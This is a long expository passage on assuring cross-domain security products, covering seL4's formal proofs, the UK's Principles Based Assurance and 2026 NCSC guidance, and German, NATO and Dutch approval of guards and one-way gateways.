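Vendors still disagree about what the old certificates are worth. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German competitor, told Aviation Today that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained them since 2011, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, because the company updated its code and evidence for each customer and public databases listed no vulnerabilities in the product. Jastroch's point is stronger for a buyer who has only the certificate. The lack of listed vulnerabilities is weak evidence, since few independent researchers can examine a kernel that runs mainly in military and commercial aircraft.

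The kernel's later history fits the NSA's new position. Green Hills Software states that a small guard made by Collins Aerospace for a US Navy training system runs on INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, the kernel's multicore successor, and that the guard's entry on the baseline list names this operating system. The company also claims that no other real-time operating system has been part of a successful Raise the Bar certification. The NCDSMO's requirements for separation kernels are not public, so outsiders can't check that claim or learn how much the old evaluation counted toward the certification. The listing covers Collins's guard, and another guard on the same kernel would need its own assessment.

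### seL4 and the proof of its code

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides a few basic mechanisms and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. With the right configuration it can serve as a separation kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code meets its specification. They did the work mainly at NICTA, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

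They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do. A more detailed one, which they generated from a working prototype, added the data structures and algorithms. They then proved that the detailed specification never does anything the abstract one rules out, and that the C code never does anything the detailed one rules out. In symbols, for every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *e*,

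results(C code, *s*, *e*) ⊆ results(abstract specification, *s*, *e*).

If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request.

seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, since the proof left out the assembly and boot code. By comparison, Kit, the first kernel whose code researchers verified directly, had about 300 lines of machine code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026).

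The proof and its supporting libraries came to 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools and research. By comparison, designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

Student projects and an effort to port seL4 to another processor had revealed 16 defects in its C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The comparison overstates the advantage of proof over testing, because the C code had not gone through anything like Green Hills's tests of every instruction and branch.

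Klein and colleagues also compared costs. An industry rule of thumb put the cost of an EAL6 evaluation at $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for a kernel of this size. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system that runs on seL4, estimates the cost of verifying seL4 at $350 per line, or about $3 million. The proof was clearly good value, but the two costs cover different work, since an evaluation also includes manuals, delivery, development security and attack tests on real hardware.

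A program that matches its specification perfectly also contains every mistake in the specification. Klein and colleagues concede this, but they respond that the abstract specification is about a third the length of the C code and easier to reason about, so people can go on to prove that the specification has the security properties they want.

### The information-flow proof

In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved the isolation property for seL4's abstract specification, and the 2009 result extended it to the C code. The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months.

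Almost half of that effort went into making the specification more precise. A specification can leave a choice open, for example which of several free identifiers the kernel assigns next. If the C code resolved that choice using a secret in High, and Low could observe the result, the code would leak information while still meeting the specification. The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a partition could observe.

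The attempt at a proof also revealed a leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs refer to kernel objects through protected references, and the kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last reference to it. If High and Low both held references to the same object, Low could delete its own and tell from the effects whether High still had one. The team solved this without changing the code. At startup, the system places a spare copy of each shared reference where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one.

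The proof depends on several assumptions, and each one leaves something for an evaluator to check:

| Assumption | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler is correct | Correct C code could become faulty machine code | A later proof about the machine code |
| Assembly and startup code are correct | The kernel could start in a state the proof does not cover | Review, or further proofs |
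| The hardware matches its description | A new processor could have a register that the kernel fails to clear between partitions | Checking the description for each processor |
| Devices do not use DMA | A network card could read another partition's memory | Disabling DMA; newer hardware can restrict it |
| The timer is the only source of interrupts | One partition could notice another's device activity | Drivers that check their devices regularly |
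| The configuration is correct | The designer could give High direct access to Low | Review, or proof of the startup configuration |

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the later proof, which shows that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C program.

The proof also leaves out timing channels. High can send Low one bit by either filling the processor's cache, a small fast memory that the partitions share, or leaving it alone. When Low runs next, its memory reads take longer if High filled the cache. With a hundred turns a second and no errors, High could send a Secret paragraph of 2,000 characters in under three minutes. The kernel can clear the cache between turns, but this slows the system. Murray and colleagues think that nobody can fully eliminate such channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best option is to reduce their bandwidth according to the risk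 at each site.

Another gap is the code that runs outside the kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* notes that because seL4 is a microkernel, complex parts such as memory management run outside it, and the kernel's proof does not cover them. The guard's filters also run outside the kernel, so the proof does not cover them either.

### The Desktop Compositor, AAMP7 and Turnstile

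The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, is an access CDS with a single screen, keyboard and mouse. Each network has its own computer. Dedicated hardware in the device combines the computers' video signals into one picture, so no computer receives another's image. Keystrokes go to one computer at a time. In a version that uses seL4, the kernel isolates the small programs that choose which one.

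This design leaves little work for software, but an error in it could still be serious. For example, the device might send a secret the user typed for the Secret network to an unclassified one. seL4's proof can't rule out such an error because it covers only the kernel, not the programs that run on it. Researchers therefore separately verified a model of the compositor's critical software.

Rockwell Collins built a separation kernel into its AAMP7G processor. The kernel is implemented in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the chip, and divides programs into partitions. The abstract of *Turnstile* (2007) states that the NSA certified the chip based "in part" on a formal proof of this kernel. The Turnstile guard used the chip to separate its core filtering from startup, audit and health monitoring, so that analysts could examine the filtering by itself. Its developers designed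 it to qualify for the highest protection level in the intelligence agencies' rules of the time.

### Proving changed code again

A proof applies to one version of a program. If somebody changes a line of the kernel, Isabelle can show automatically which parts of the proof no longer work, but people have had to repair them. Klein and colleagues recorded how much work this took:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to prove it again |
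|---|---|
| Local optimization | Low, and roughly proportional to the size of the change |
| New operation that combines existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use reply permissions, under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change was small, but it affected rules that many other parts of the proof relied on. A vendor therefore can't estimate the cost of a kernel update from the number of lines changed.

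Version 5.1, the repaired guard from the earlier example, would cause less trouble because its new picture library would run inside a partition, and the kernel's proof holds even if programs in the partitions are hostile. The vendor would still have to retest the filter, but the evidence for isolation would remain valid.

Larger systems are disproportionately harder to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects suggesting that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* therefore recommends dividing an operating system into small modules with simple specifications and using seL4 to isolate them. If the square rule held exactly, ten independent modules would need about a tenth of the proof effort of a single block with the same total specification. The saving would be smaller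 in practice because developers must also prove that the modules work together.

Several groups are trying to automate the work with language models. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang et al. (2026) apply one to seL4's proofs and report a 53.88% success rate in one of their tests. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general reasoning models that recognized a theorem from seL4 but could not prove it, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. This was a single theorem, and newer models may well succeed. The paper's own method combines a specially trained model with fixed rules that repair the model's suggestions.

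Language models suit proof repair because Isabelle rejects invalid proofs regardless of their source, so a model's mistakes do little harm. If models could repair most broken proofs, a kernel patch might take days of work instead of months. Reviewers would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, because Isabelle also accepts a correct proof of a statement that someone has weakened to make it easier to prove.

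### What an approving official gains from a proof

A proof can replace some testing. Evaluators of a guard on seL4 would have little reason to spend weeks sending malformed requests to the verified kernel code. Murray and colleagues argue that evaluators could instead concentrate on checking the proof's listed assumptions, which is much simpler than establishing isolation from scratch.

None of the approval schemes described so far accepts a proof alone. The NSA had its own team attack INTEGRITY-178B after the laboratory finished its work, and the Fox diode's EAL7 evaluation required tests as well as a formal model. New Zealand's GCSB advises agencies to build cross-domain systems from products that have completed a high-assurance evaluation, but agencies with Secret or Confidential networks must consult the GCSB on each design and follow its directions.

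This caution is reasonable because the theorem does not cover most of the dangers to a guard. An official deciding whether to approve a guard built on seL4 would need the site's configuration, evidence about the processor and devices, test results for the filters, and a measurement of how many bits per second High can signal to Low through the cache.

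## The United Kingdom's move from product certificates to risk statements

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, has dropped most of its pass-or-fail product certificates. Under its new method, Principles Based Assurance (PBA), an evaluator reports which claims about a product the evidence supports and, as the main result, which risks the evidence leaves open for the buyer to manage.

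### The end of Commercial Product Assurance

The certificates were issued under Commercial Product Assurance (CPA), a scheme launched in 2011 by CESG, then GCHQ's information-security arm. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023) describes CPA as a lighter route to certification than Common Criteria, which had a reputation for being expensive and slow. Spencer, a researcher at the University of Warwick, interviewed more than 30 people for the study and read reports from British evaluations.

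CESG wrote detailed design requirements, called security characteristics, for each class of product. A separate build standard covered the developer's engineering practices. According to CESG's *A CPA Update*, the build standard gave reason to expect that a product's quality would not fall while its certificate was valid. The scheme therefore relied partly on the people who would develop later versions of a guard, and not only on the version evaluated. A private laboratory evaluated each product, the product passed or failed, and buyers looked it up on a list.

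The complaints about CPA soon resembled those about Common Criteria. Evaluations took time and money, some vendors did not take part, and new products usually had no certificate because the process lagged behind the market. Critics thought the fixed requirements encouraged box-ticking. Spencer adds that a buyer could choose a certified product over a better uncertified one, because the buyer could blame the certificate if anything went wrong. Since the government had prescribed details of the design, it also shared responsibility for them with the developer.

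The NCSC also stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates on 1 October 2019. According to the NCSC's *Common Criteria*, evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to UK security as a whole, and few buyers or developers wanted the certificates. The UK still recognizes certificates issued by other countries.

In 2020 the NCSC announced that it would phase out CPA as well. According to Armour Comms' *CPA is changing*, a notice from a vendor certified since 2016, the NCSC stopped accepting anything except smart-metering products, and other products left the list as their certificates expired. Blancco's *Is Your Data Sanitization Method Compliant as NCSC CPA Certification Changes?* (2024) claims that the change left thousands of businesses in "a state of confusion". Blancco sells data-erasure software and may exaggerate, but a firm that needed independent validation for a government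 tender had to find another certificate.

CPA continued for smart meters because UK rules require them to have a certificate. SECCo's *Transition of CPA Scheme Ownership to SSC* records that the energy ministry confirmed in May 2024 that the scheme would pass from the NCSC to an industry committee. The exception makes sense because a regulator deciding which meters may go into homes needs a pass-or-fail result.

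### The 2021 white paper

The NCSC set out principles based assurance (PBA) in a white paper in 2021. Helen L, head of the NCSC's technical assurance group, says in UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* that checklists work best in a static environment, where evaluators know exactly how people will use a product and threats change little. The NCSC also wanted to assess technology beyond security products, including quantum devices, according to Quantum Communications Hub's *Industry, Government, Media News*.

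Much of the method comes from safety regulation. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen criticized rules that imposed solutions instead of objectives. Cullen wanted operators to set out a reasoned case that their platforms were safe. In the 1990s the consultancy Adelard developed a framework called "claims, arguments, evidence" for organizing such cases, and the NCSC adopted it for PBA. An evaluator breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to check, and explains how the narrow claims together justify the broad one. Spencer points out that Common Criteria and CPA reports match evidence only to the narrow claims, so a reader can't easily see why those claims justify confidence in the whole product.

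### Five steps from a principle to a risk

Duncan A, in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, describes the procedure. He is the NCSC's principal technical director for assurance.

1. The NCSC publishes security principles for a class of technology. A principle states an outcome and leaves the means to the developer.
2. Because the principles are too loose for repeatable assessments, the NCSC rewrites them in a document called Assurance Principles and Claims (APC). Under each principle it lists ideal claims. If all of them hold, the product achieves what the principle intends.
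3. The manufacturer writes a claims document for its own product. It selects and refines relevant claims from all the APCs, and for a new kind of product it can propose different ones.
4. The manufacturer or a laboratory gathers evidence for or against each claim. The evidence can come from tests, source code, design documents, physical inspection or interviews with developers.
5. If the evidence rebuts a claim, or supports it only in part, the assessor writes down the resulting risk. The product's users have to manage that risk.

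A manufacturer can do all this itself. If an approved laboratory validates the evidence and the risk statement, the NCSC issues a certificate, which confirms only that the proper process was followed. A product with serious unresolved risks could therefore have a valid certificate.

### One claim about the planner's guard

One of the NCSC's principles for cross-domain solutions is that a product that exports data should "protect against the unauthorised export of information". Spencer notes that this does not require the product to make unauthorized export impossible. Protection is always relative to a threat, so the evaluator has to decide what kind of attacker a typical customer faces.

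The NCSC lists defensive techniques under each principle. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure that goes through the principles one by one, gives four for exports:

- keep exported data to a minimum, with nothing superfluous in it;
- allow exports only for authorized uses by authenticated users;
- authorize each release and bind the data to the authorization, so that nobody can swap the file after a reviewer has approved it;
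- match requests with responses, so that a reply can't leave unless somebody asked for it.

The maker of the planner's guard might turn the first technique into a claim that a released report contains only information the reviewer could see. The supporting argument would be that the guard rebuilds each report from the visible content alone.

The evaluator tests this claim by hiding a Secret sentence in several places. The guard removes the sentence from the document's properties and from the document's record of deleted text. But by default the guard copies pictures unchanged, so a sentence hidden in a photograph's data reaches the low side. Source code review confirms that no other filter examines pictures. The evidence therefore supports the claim for text but rebuts it for pictures.

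In a pass-or-fail scheme, the maker might now remove pictures from the scope of the evaluation, much as the Data Guard evaluation excluded the vendor's XML filter. Under PBA, the evaluator instead reports the residual risk that a person with access to the Secret network can smuggle data out in a picture without a reviewer noticing. The air base can block pictures, restrict who may send them, add a separate picture filter, or accept the risk because the mission needs photographs.

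The NCSC piloted PBA on cross-domain products, and Spencer combined observations from the reports into a fictionalized report summary. In it, the product worked as expected and the evaluators could not get around its controls, but the default configuration left insiders several ways to take data out. Closing them would have made the product harder to use, and according to the summary, many organizations would do better to rely on other controls. Large volumes of messages could also put the product out of service, so the customer would have to limit the rate of traffic elsewhere in the system.

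The pilot also exposed a weakness of the method. One developer was unsure whether the evaluation covered the operating system under its product. An evaluator has more freedom under PBA than under a fixed standard, so the parties have to agree on what the evaluation covers before the work starts. Spencer also warns that a product may implement all four techniques and still not justify the principle, so an evaluator cannot simply tick them off.

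### Thirteen principles and the attacks behind them

The export principle is one of 13. The NCSC developed them through pilots with public and private organizations and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Each describes protection against a type of attack, and they fall into eight groups:

| What the attacker tries to do | Principles | Some of the techniques |
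|---|---|---|
| Break in with malformed network traffic | Network protocol attack protection | Separate import and export paths; one-way hardware; a protocol break |
| Break in with a malicious file | Content-based attack protection | Convert complex files into simple ones and verify their structure |
| Take secrets out | Protection against unauthorized export | The four techniques above |
| Spread from one part of the product to another, or stay after breaking in | Session isolation; persistent compromise protection; patching; component integrity | Reset software after each use; return the system to a known good state |
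| Pose as a user, or take over the administrators' tools | Authentication; management | Separate management traffic; never let a less trusted part control a more trusted one |
| Read or alter data on the wire or in storage | Data-in-transit protection; data-at-rest protection | Encryption; a physically secure site |
| Profit from users' mistakes | People and the cross-domain solution | Show users which domain they are in; safe default settings |
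| Go unnoticed | Auditing and accounting | Monitor exports, failures and configuration changes |

The first three groups have much in common with Raise the Bar, including the use of one-way hardware and content verification. But the British principles are public, so a company without a government sponsor can read them, design to them and ask a supplier how well its product meets them. The supplier may offer only a self-assessment in a brochure, as Everfox does.

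### The May 2026 guidance

In May 2026 the NCSC published guidance that, for new designs, largely replaces the 13 principles. The NCSC now uses the term "cross domain" for an approach to understanding and reducing the risks in an organization's data flows. In its opening text, which Cyber Exchange's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) reproduces, the NCSC rejects the idea that cross domain is "just a single appliance which sits between two networks" and eliminates risk.

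The designer replaces the appliance with a pipeline, a sequence of functions that each add confidence in the data as it moves between zones of different trust. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that the designer first has to understand which data must flow, which systems the flows connect and who might attack them. The pipeline for the weather file would run from the forecast office to the planner's screen. One component might end the network connection, another might convert the forecast into a simple format, and a third might verify it in hardware. The components could come from different suppliers, and some might be services the base already runs.

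The NCSC now writes for any organization that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a successful one, not only for the military and intelligence agencies. It assumes that attackers can develop or obtain exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the supplier doesn't yet know of and so hasn't patched) and can chain several attacks together. Operators of critical infrastructure are an obvious audience, and in January the NCSC (2026) and its foreign partners had already issued guidance on industrial connectivity.

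Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the guidance contains six new design principles and that the NCSC no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end architectures. But Digital Watch adds that the 13 old principles will remain part of PBA in the medium term. Until that changes, a laboratory may assess a new product against principles that the NCSC no longer recommends for new architectures. The NCSC is also retiring its old design patterns for importing and exporting data before it has finished the new ones. techUK's *Cross domain*, the technology trade body's invitation to a session on 1 October 2026, asked members to help shape the next stages of the work.

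When a guard is one of five components in a pipeline, evidence about the guard doesn't establish that the other four work or that there is no route around them. A risk statement is more useful than a certificate in this case because the architect can see from it what the other components have to do. In the pilot summary, for example, another part of the system had to limit the traffic.

### Cyber Resilience Testing and the Acubed case

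PBA was slow to become a service that vendors could buy. In December 2022 Duncan A planned a limited launch for 2023 and a wider one from April 2024. The NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance QComms Sector 1* (2024) shows that work on the service was only about to begin in May 2024. The resulting service is Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT), which private laboratories called Cyber Resilience Test Facilities carry out with the NCSC's approval. NCC Group (2025) announced in July 2025 that it was one of three such facilities at launch. Infinum's later announcement, *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*, puts the number at four.

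In *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT's entry into international markets* (2026), NCC Group describes its assessment of XD-CORE, a platform that connects systems at different classification levels. Acubed IT, a British company, makes the platform. Over several months, NCC Group examined how Acubed had designed the product, how it managed risks and what evidence it had for its claims. The engineers knew much of this but had not written it down, and some staff resisted doing so at first. NCC Group emphasizes that the assessment had no pass or fail result.

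NCC Group, the assessor, published this account on its website to attract customers, and the only other people quoted are Acubed's chief executive and one of Acubed's managers. They call the assessment a "game changer" that made the product stronger, but the only specific improvements they mention are in how the company documents and explains the product. NCC Group doesn't disclose the risks it found, which are supposed to be the method's main output. It also writes in the headline material that Acubed "met" the NCSC's expectations, which a hurried buyer will read as a pass.

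### A test for common attackers

The NCSC distinguishes two levels of threat, commodity and elevated, which the law firm Wiggin explains in its summary, *National Cyber Security Centre publishes Design guidelines for high assurance products*. A commodity threat uses tools and techniques that are openly available, cheap and simple to apply. An elevated threat takes long research and large investment, so only states and the best-funded criminals can pose one.

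The NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* confirms that CRT assumes a commodity threat. But cross-domain products exist largely to keep out state attackers, and the May 2026 guidance assumes attackers who can exploit flaws nobody else knows about. A laboratory could therefore follow the CRT rules exactly without trying the attacks that worry the owner of a Secret network.

Under the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), CRT is also limited to how well a product withstands attack through its public-facing connections. Assessors don't examine how well the product does its job. The document's 18 principles and 70 claims cover matters such as the developer's build environment, default passwords, security updates and logs. None concerns whether a guard's filters would find a Secret paragraph, so a guard could do well on all 70 claims and still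 release the planner's report with the paragraph in it.

Starting with commodity threats makes sense because attackers of every ability try widely available tools first. A product that resists those tools is already hard to attack, and one that doesn't should not be on a classified network. CRT can therefore set a minimum for a guard, but it can't establish that the guard is good enough.

### What remains for high-threat products

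The CRT document advises developers who face an elevated threat and want their hardware assessed to consult the NCSC or a test facility. The NCSC has also published design guidelines for high-assurance products, which assessors can use together with the cross-domain principles. These are guidance and do not lead to a certificate.

The most developed route is older than PBA. Under the CESG Tailored Assurance Scheme (CTAS), the NCSC commissions an evaluation for a particular government customer. Spencer describes how it works:

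1. The NCSC helps to specify the requirements, and the parties draw up a work programme of simple claims, for example that the system logs every change to its configuration.
2. The NCSC reviews the logic of the programme and approves it before any testing.
3. A private laboratory gathers the evidence.
4. NCSC specialists, who know the customer's circumstances, write the findings and recommendations. The result can be a partial pass.

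CTAS still appears to be in use. In September 2025, the national accreditation body listed the scheme's methodology among those for which it accredits a KPMG laboratory (UKAS, 2025). A CTAS evaluation covers one customer's needs and is expensive, so buyers use it mainly where security is critical, as in military systems.

The armed forces also have their own control. Under the October 2023 version of the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *Rule 9*, an MOD architecture team owns the cross-domain design for high-threat connections. It can let others design lower-threat connections and approve the result.

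Under these arrangements, a private company that expects attacks by a foreign state can pay a laboratory for a one-off evaluation, but without a government customer, it would not have the NCSC review the plan or NCSC specialists interpret the results. This gap is partly deliberate, because PBA was meant to offer something between a simple certificate and an expensive bespoke report. Even the fictionalized pilot summary, which concerns a product for classified networks, includes a warning that time-limited testing can't give comprehensive assurance against advanced attackers.

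### Scope, speed, candour and the buyer's work

PBA's clearest advantage is its broad scope. A vendor whose unusual device fits no US protection profile can propose its own claims, and an evaluator can report usefully on a product that meets only some of the principles. The drawback is that the developer has a large say in what is evaluated, as with a Common Criteria security target.

There is little evidence about PBA's speed. In 2023 Spencer thought that it might be faster than the older schemes but that only experience would show it, and Acubed's "several months" is not quick. PBA is more promising for updates. Duncan A expects manufacturers to build the claims and evidence into their engineering, so that they can issue a new assurance statement as the product changes. Evidence about version 5.0 of a guard could then carry over to 5.1 wherever the patch had changed nothing relevant. But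 somebody has to pay for the revision, and Spencer found no easy answer. If the NCSC requires developers to keep reports current, fewer may take part, but if it leaves the matter to them, customers will trust the reports less. The study recommends fixed prices in each contract for minor updates.

How candid the reports are depends on the laboratories and on who can read them. A vendor that dislikes one report might commission another from a different laboratory, so Spencer proposes a central register and a rule that each new report must refer to earlier ones. Laboratories may differ in how cautious they are. A laboratory might also be tempted to mark claims as unsupported to sell more testing.

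The change burdens buyers most. They used to look for a product's name on a list, but now they have to read an argument, work out which risks matter on their own network, and take responsibility for accepting them. The NCSC wants this because it makes blame harder to shift, but it requires expertise that many organizations don't have. If one guard has a report listing five risks and a rival has no report, a buyer may well choose the rival, even though its risks are unknown rather than absent. Spencer urged the NCSC to study real purchases of this kind to find out whether buyers understand the reports and weigh them properly.

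Officials on bodies like the Pentagon's DSAWG are used to risk ratings and would find a PBA report more useful than a certificate. A small company without security staff may have to hire a consultant to interpret the report.

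## National and NATO approval of one-way gateways in Europe

Germany, the Netherlands and France still approve or reject products for use on classified networks, whereas under the British method buyers decide whether a product is safe enough. Each approval is for a named level, such as Secret, and requires more than a Common Criteria certificate. Because a certificate confirms claims that the developer largely chose, national authorities apply their own criteria and attach conditions to a product's use. NATO and the European Union build on these national approvals, so a gateway may go through several evaluations before an allied headquarters can connect it.

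### How Germany approves a product

Germany's federal secrecy rules, the Verschlusssachenanweisung (VSA), require agencies to use approved products for certain security functions on classified systems. Only the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) can approve these products. BSI counts separating networks with different maximum classifications as one of these functions, so the rules cover guards, diodes and one-way gateways. According to BSI's *Authorisation*, each approval specifies the highest classification the product may protect. The four German levels are VS-NfD (for official use only), VS-Vertraulich, Geheim and Streng Geheim, which correspond roughly to Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

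The BSI also runs the German Common Criteria scheme, so the same office can issue two quite different documents for one product:

| Point | Common Criteria certificate | Approval for classified use |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any IT product with security functions | Products that protect classified information |
| Who starts the process | The manufacturer | A federal agency that needs the product |
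| Who evaluates | A laboratory that the BSI has recognized | The BSI, with outside help for tasks such as measuring emissions |
| Criteria | Published international standard | Unpublished BSI criteria, based on NATO and EU guidelines |
| Result | Confirmation of the claims in the security target | Permission to protect information up to a named level |
| Who sees the details | Anyone can read the report and security target | Authorized users receive the approval and its conditions |

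BSI describes the procedure in enough detail to follow an application through it:

1. A federal agency applies and proves that it needs the product. A manufacturer cannot apply alone.
2. The manufacturer supplies at least a draft security target, a description of the security architecture and an informal account of the cryptography.
3. The BSI makes a preliminary check of whether it could approve the product at all. It can stop the procedure then or later, for example if the manufacturer does not cooperate.
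4. The BSI evaluates the product. The manufacturer provides the detailed design, source code, test evidence and a vulnerability analysis, and may also have to lend test systems and measuring equipment.
5. The BSI approves an exact version for a limited time, with conditions on how agencies may use and operate it.
6. The agency decides whether to put its own system into operation.

The sixth step corresponds to authorization in the United States. cryptovision's *Anpassung der VSA und ihre Auswirkung auf den Einsatz zugelassener IT-Sicherheitsprodukte* (2023), a vendor's slides on the amended secrecy rules, likewise separates the BSI's approval of the product under section 51 from the decision under section 50 to release the system for use.

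The BSI restricts applications because its capacity for evaluations is "severely limited". For the same reason, an agency must use an approved product if one already has the functions it needs. This spares the evaluators from testing similar guards, but it also protects the first manufacturer to win approval. A competitor has to find an agency whose needs the existing product does not meet, and a guard that is only cheaper or better designed may not qualify.

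A new programme in Freital, Saxony, may ease the shortage. IT-Planungsrat's 2026 slides, *Geheim und digital*, describe how it brings manufacturers together with agencies that need products for the Geheim level. The programme includes test installations for evaluation, approval and penetration testing, where manufacturers could find problems before submitting a final version. The slides are too recent for any evidence of shorter waiting times.

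### What the BSI checks beyond an evaluation

The BSI keeps its criteria, its methods and much of its reasoning confidential, so outsiders know only partly how it decides on approvals. It bases the structure of its document requirements on the Common Criteria and adapts them to classified use, requiring more proof for higher levels. Much of the evidence it requests would therefore be familiar to a Common Criteria laboratory.

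The BSI's additional work includes assessing a product's cryptography on a scale that runs from "standard" for Restricted information to "high" for Secret. It may also have the product's electromagnetic emissions measured, because an eavesdropper outside the building could recover data from them. Neither the Fox diode's security target nor Everfox's includes any claim about emissions, so the products' certificates give buyers no assurance about them.

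The BSI can also prevent a manufacturer from leaving awkward functions out of the evaluation through requirements profiles, which it draws up for particular kinds of product with manufacturers, agencies and operators. These profiles resemble Common Criteria protection profiles, but users of classified systems help to write them. The BSI published its first catalogue of the relevant product classes in April 2020, in a document implementing the VSA (BSI, 2020).

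### Time limits, new versions and temporary permits

Every German approval has an end date, but the BSI does not publish a standard validity period. It usually extends an approval at least once if the product still meets the requirements for its level. The BSI also gives no typical duration for the approval procedure, which it says depends on the classification, the product's complexity, the amount of testing and the cooperation of the parties. It charges no fee for the procedure, but the manufacturer and the agency must cover their own costs of supporting it.

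German approvals cover only the product versions they name, so a German air base could not process classified information on version 5.1 of the repaired guard while the approval named only 5.0. The manufacturer would have to report the change. The BSI would then usually evaluate only the altered parts that affect security and update the approval. The public rules set no deadline for this process and do not mention an exception for urgent patches.

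If no approved product exists, or the BSI cannot approve one in time, an agency can ask for a temporary permit to use another product. The BSI can limit the permit's duration and restrict how the agency operates the product. Where possible, it also gives the agency a list of known vulnerabilities and the risks they create. The agency must then write a risk analysis, prescribe measures against those risks and accept the remaining risk. German officials therefore get something close to a British risk statement, but mainly for products the BSI has not approved.

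Private companies can obtain approved products in limited circumstances. A firm working on a federal or state contract that involves classified information needs them anyway. BSI also allows sales to other companies at particular risk of industrial espionage, if the Federal Ministry of the Interior confirms the risk and considers the sale to be in the public interest. The company must sign a contract in which it agrees to:

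- protect the device under the rules for VS-NfD material and an agreed security concept;
- let the BSI or another trusted institution take part in distributing cryptographic keys;
- use the device abroad only with the BSI's agreement;
- return it when the company no longer needs it;
- appoint someone to ensure that the company keeps to these terms.

These terms still refer to the 2006 version of the secrecy rules, so a company would need to check whether the ministry applies them unchanged. Unlike the US baseline list, they give a firm without a government contract a published way to buy approved equipment, but they do not let the firm request an evaluation of a new device.

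### The SDoT Security Gateway

The SDoT Security Gateway, from the Cologne company infodas, is an example of a single product with many approvals. Despite its name, it is a guard that moves data in both directions. According to infodas' *SDoT Security Gateway/Express*, the guard breaks the network protocol, filters structured messages and checks the security labels on other files. The German navy's six F126 frigates will carry it, and a faster version will be part of the modernized AWACS, NATO's airborne radar aircraft.

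The planner's report would need a trustworthy label before the gateway could release it. If an attacker could change "Secret" to "Restricted", the gateway would apply the wrong rule. The label therefore needs cryptographic protection, so the gateway must meet stricter rules than a plain diode.

infodas claims approvals for German, EU and NATO SECRET. The BSI keeps a public list of approved products, known as BSI document 7164, but distributes the approval documents and their conditions only to authorized users through an internal site. A foreign buyer therefore can't tell from the vendor's claim whether, for example, the German approval prohibits certain file types or requires a second filter.

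On 2 March 2021, infodas (2021) announced that NATO's Military Committee had approved the gateway after SECAN, the alliance's own evaluation agency, spent two years on a further evaluation. According to infodas, a second EU member state evaluated the gateway before the Council of the European Union approved it.

The Common Criteria certificate came last. BSI (2021) certified version 6.2i at EAL4 with an added requirement for handling flaws, and recorded that the product followed no protection profile. infodas' *Common Criteria EAL4+ certification for SDoT Security Gateway Cross Domain Solution* confirms that the gateway held all three SECRET approvals by then, so the certificate could not have been a condition for them. It was probably more useful for selling to buyers outside the classified sector, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

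That certificate expired on 27 September 2026, and sec-certs' *SDoT Security Gateway, Version 6.2i* lists it as archived. The expiry does not by itself end the approvals for classified use, which have separate terms. infodas (2025) announced in February 2025 that the BSI had issued a newer certificate, at EAL5 with additions, for another infodas product, the SDoT Software Data Diode. As its name indicates, this product enforces the one-way rule in software.

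The SDoT Labelling Service, a companion product that attaches the labels the gateway checks, received NATO SECRET approval about four years after German SECRET approval. infodas dates the German approval to September 2020. In December 2021, infodas (2021) announced that the service had since been approved to apply NATO and EU RESTRICTED labels. An advertisement in the magazine NITECH dates the NATO SECRET approval to October 2024. The dates don't show how much of the four years infodas spent changing the product or waiting for an evaluator.

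### Dutch deployment advice

In the Netherlands, the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) evaluates products for classified use and issues a deployment advice, which sets conditions for each product at a given classification level. *Network Encryption Solutions* (2026), a brochure from the Dutch vendor Technolution, describes advice for levels from departmental confidential up to the Dutch equivalent of Top Secret. Agencies can request the advice from the AIVD unit that evaluated the product.

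The Dutch also have a baseline scheme that gives private laboratories a larger role than they have in Germany. AIVD's *Baseline Security Product Assessment* (2020) describes three steps. A sponsor selects a laboratory and prepares the assessment, the laboratory examines the product and writes a report, and the government supervisor checks the report. If the result is positive, the supervisor publishes a statement of conformity and deployment advice.

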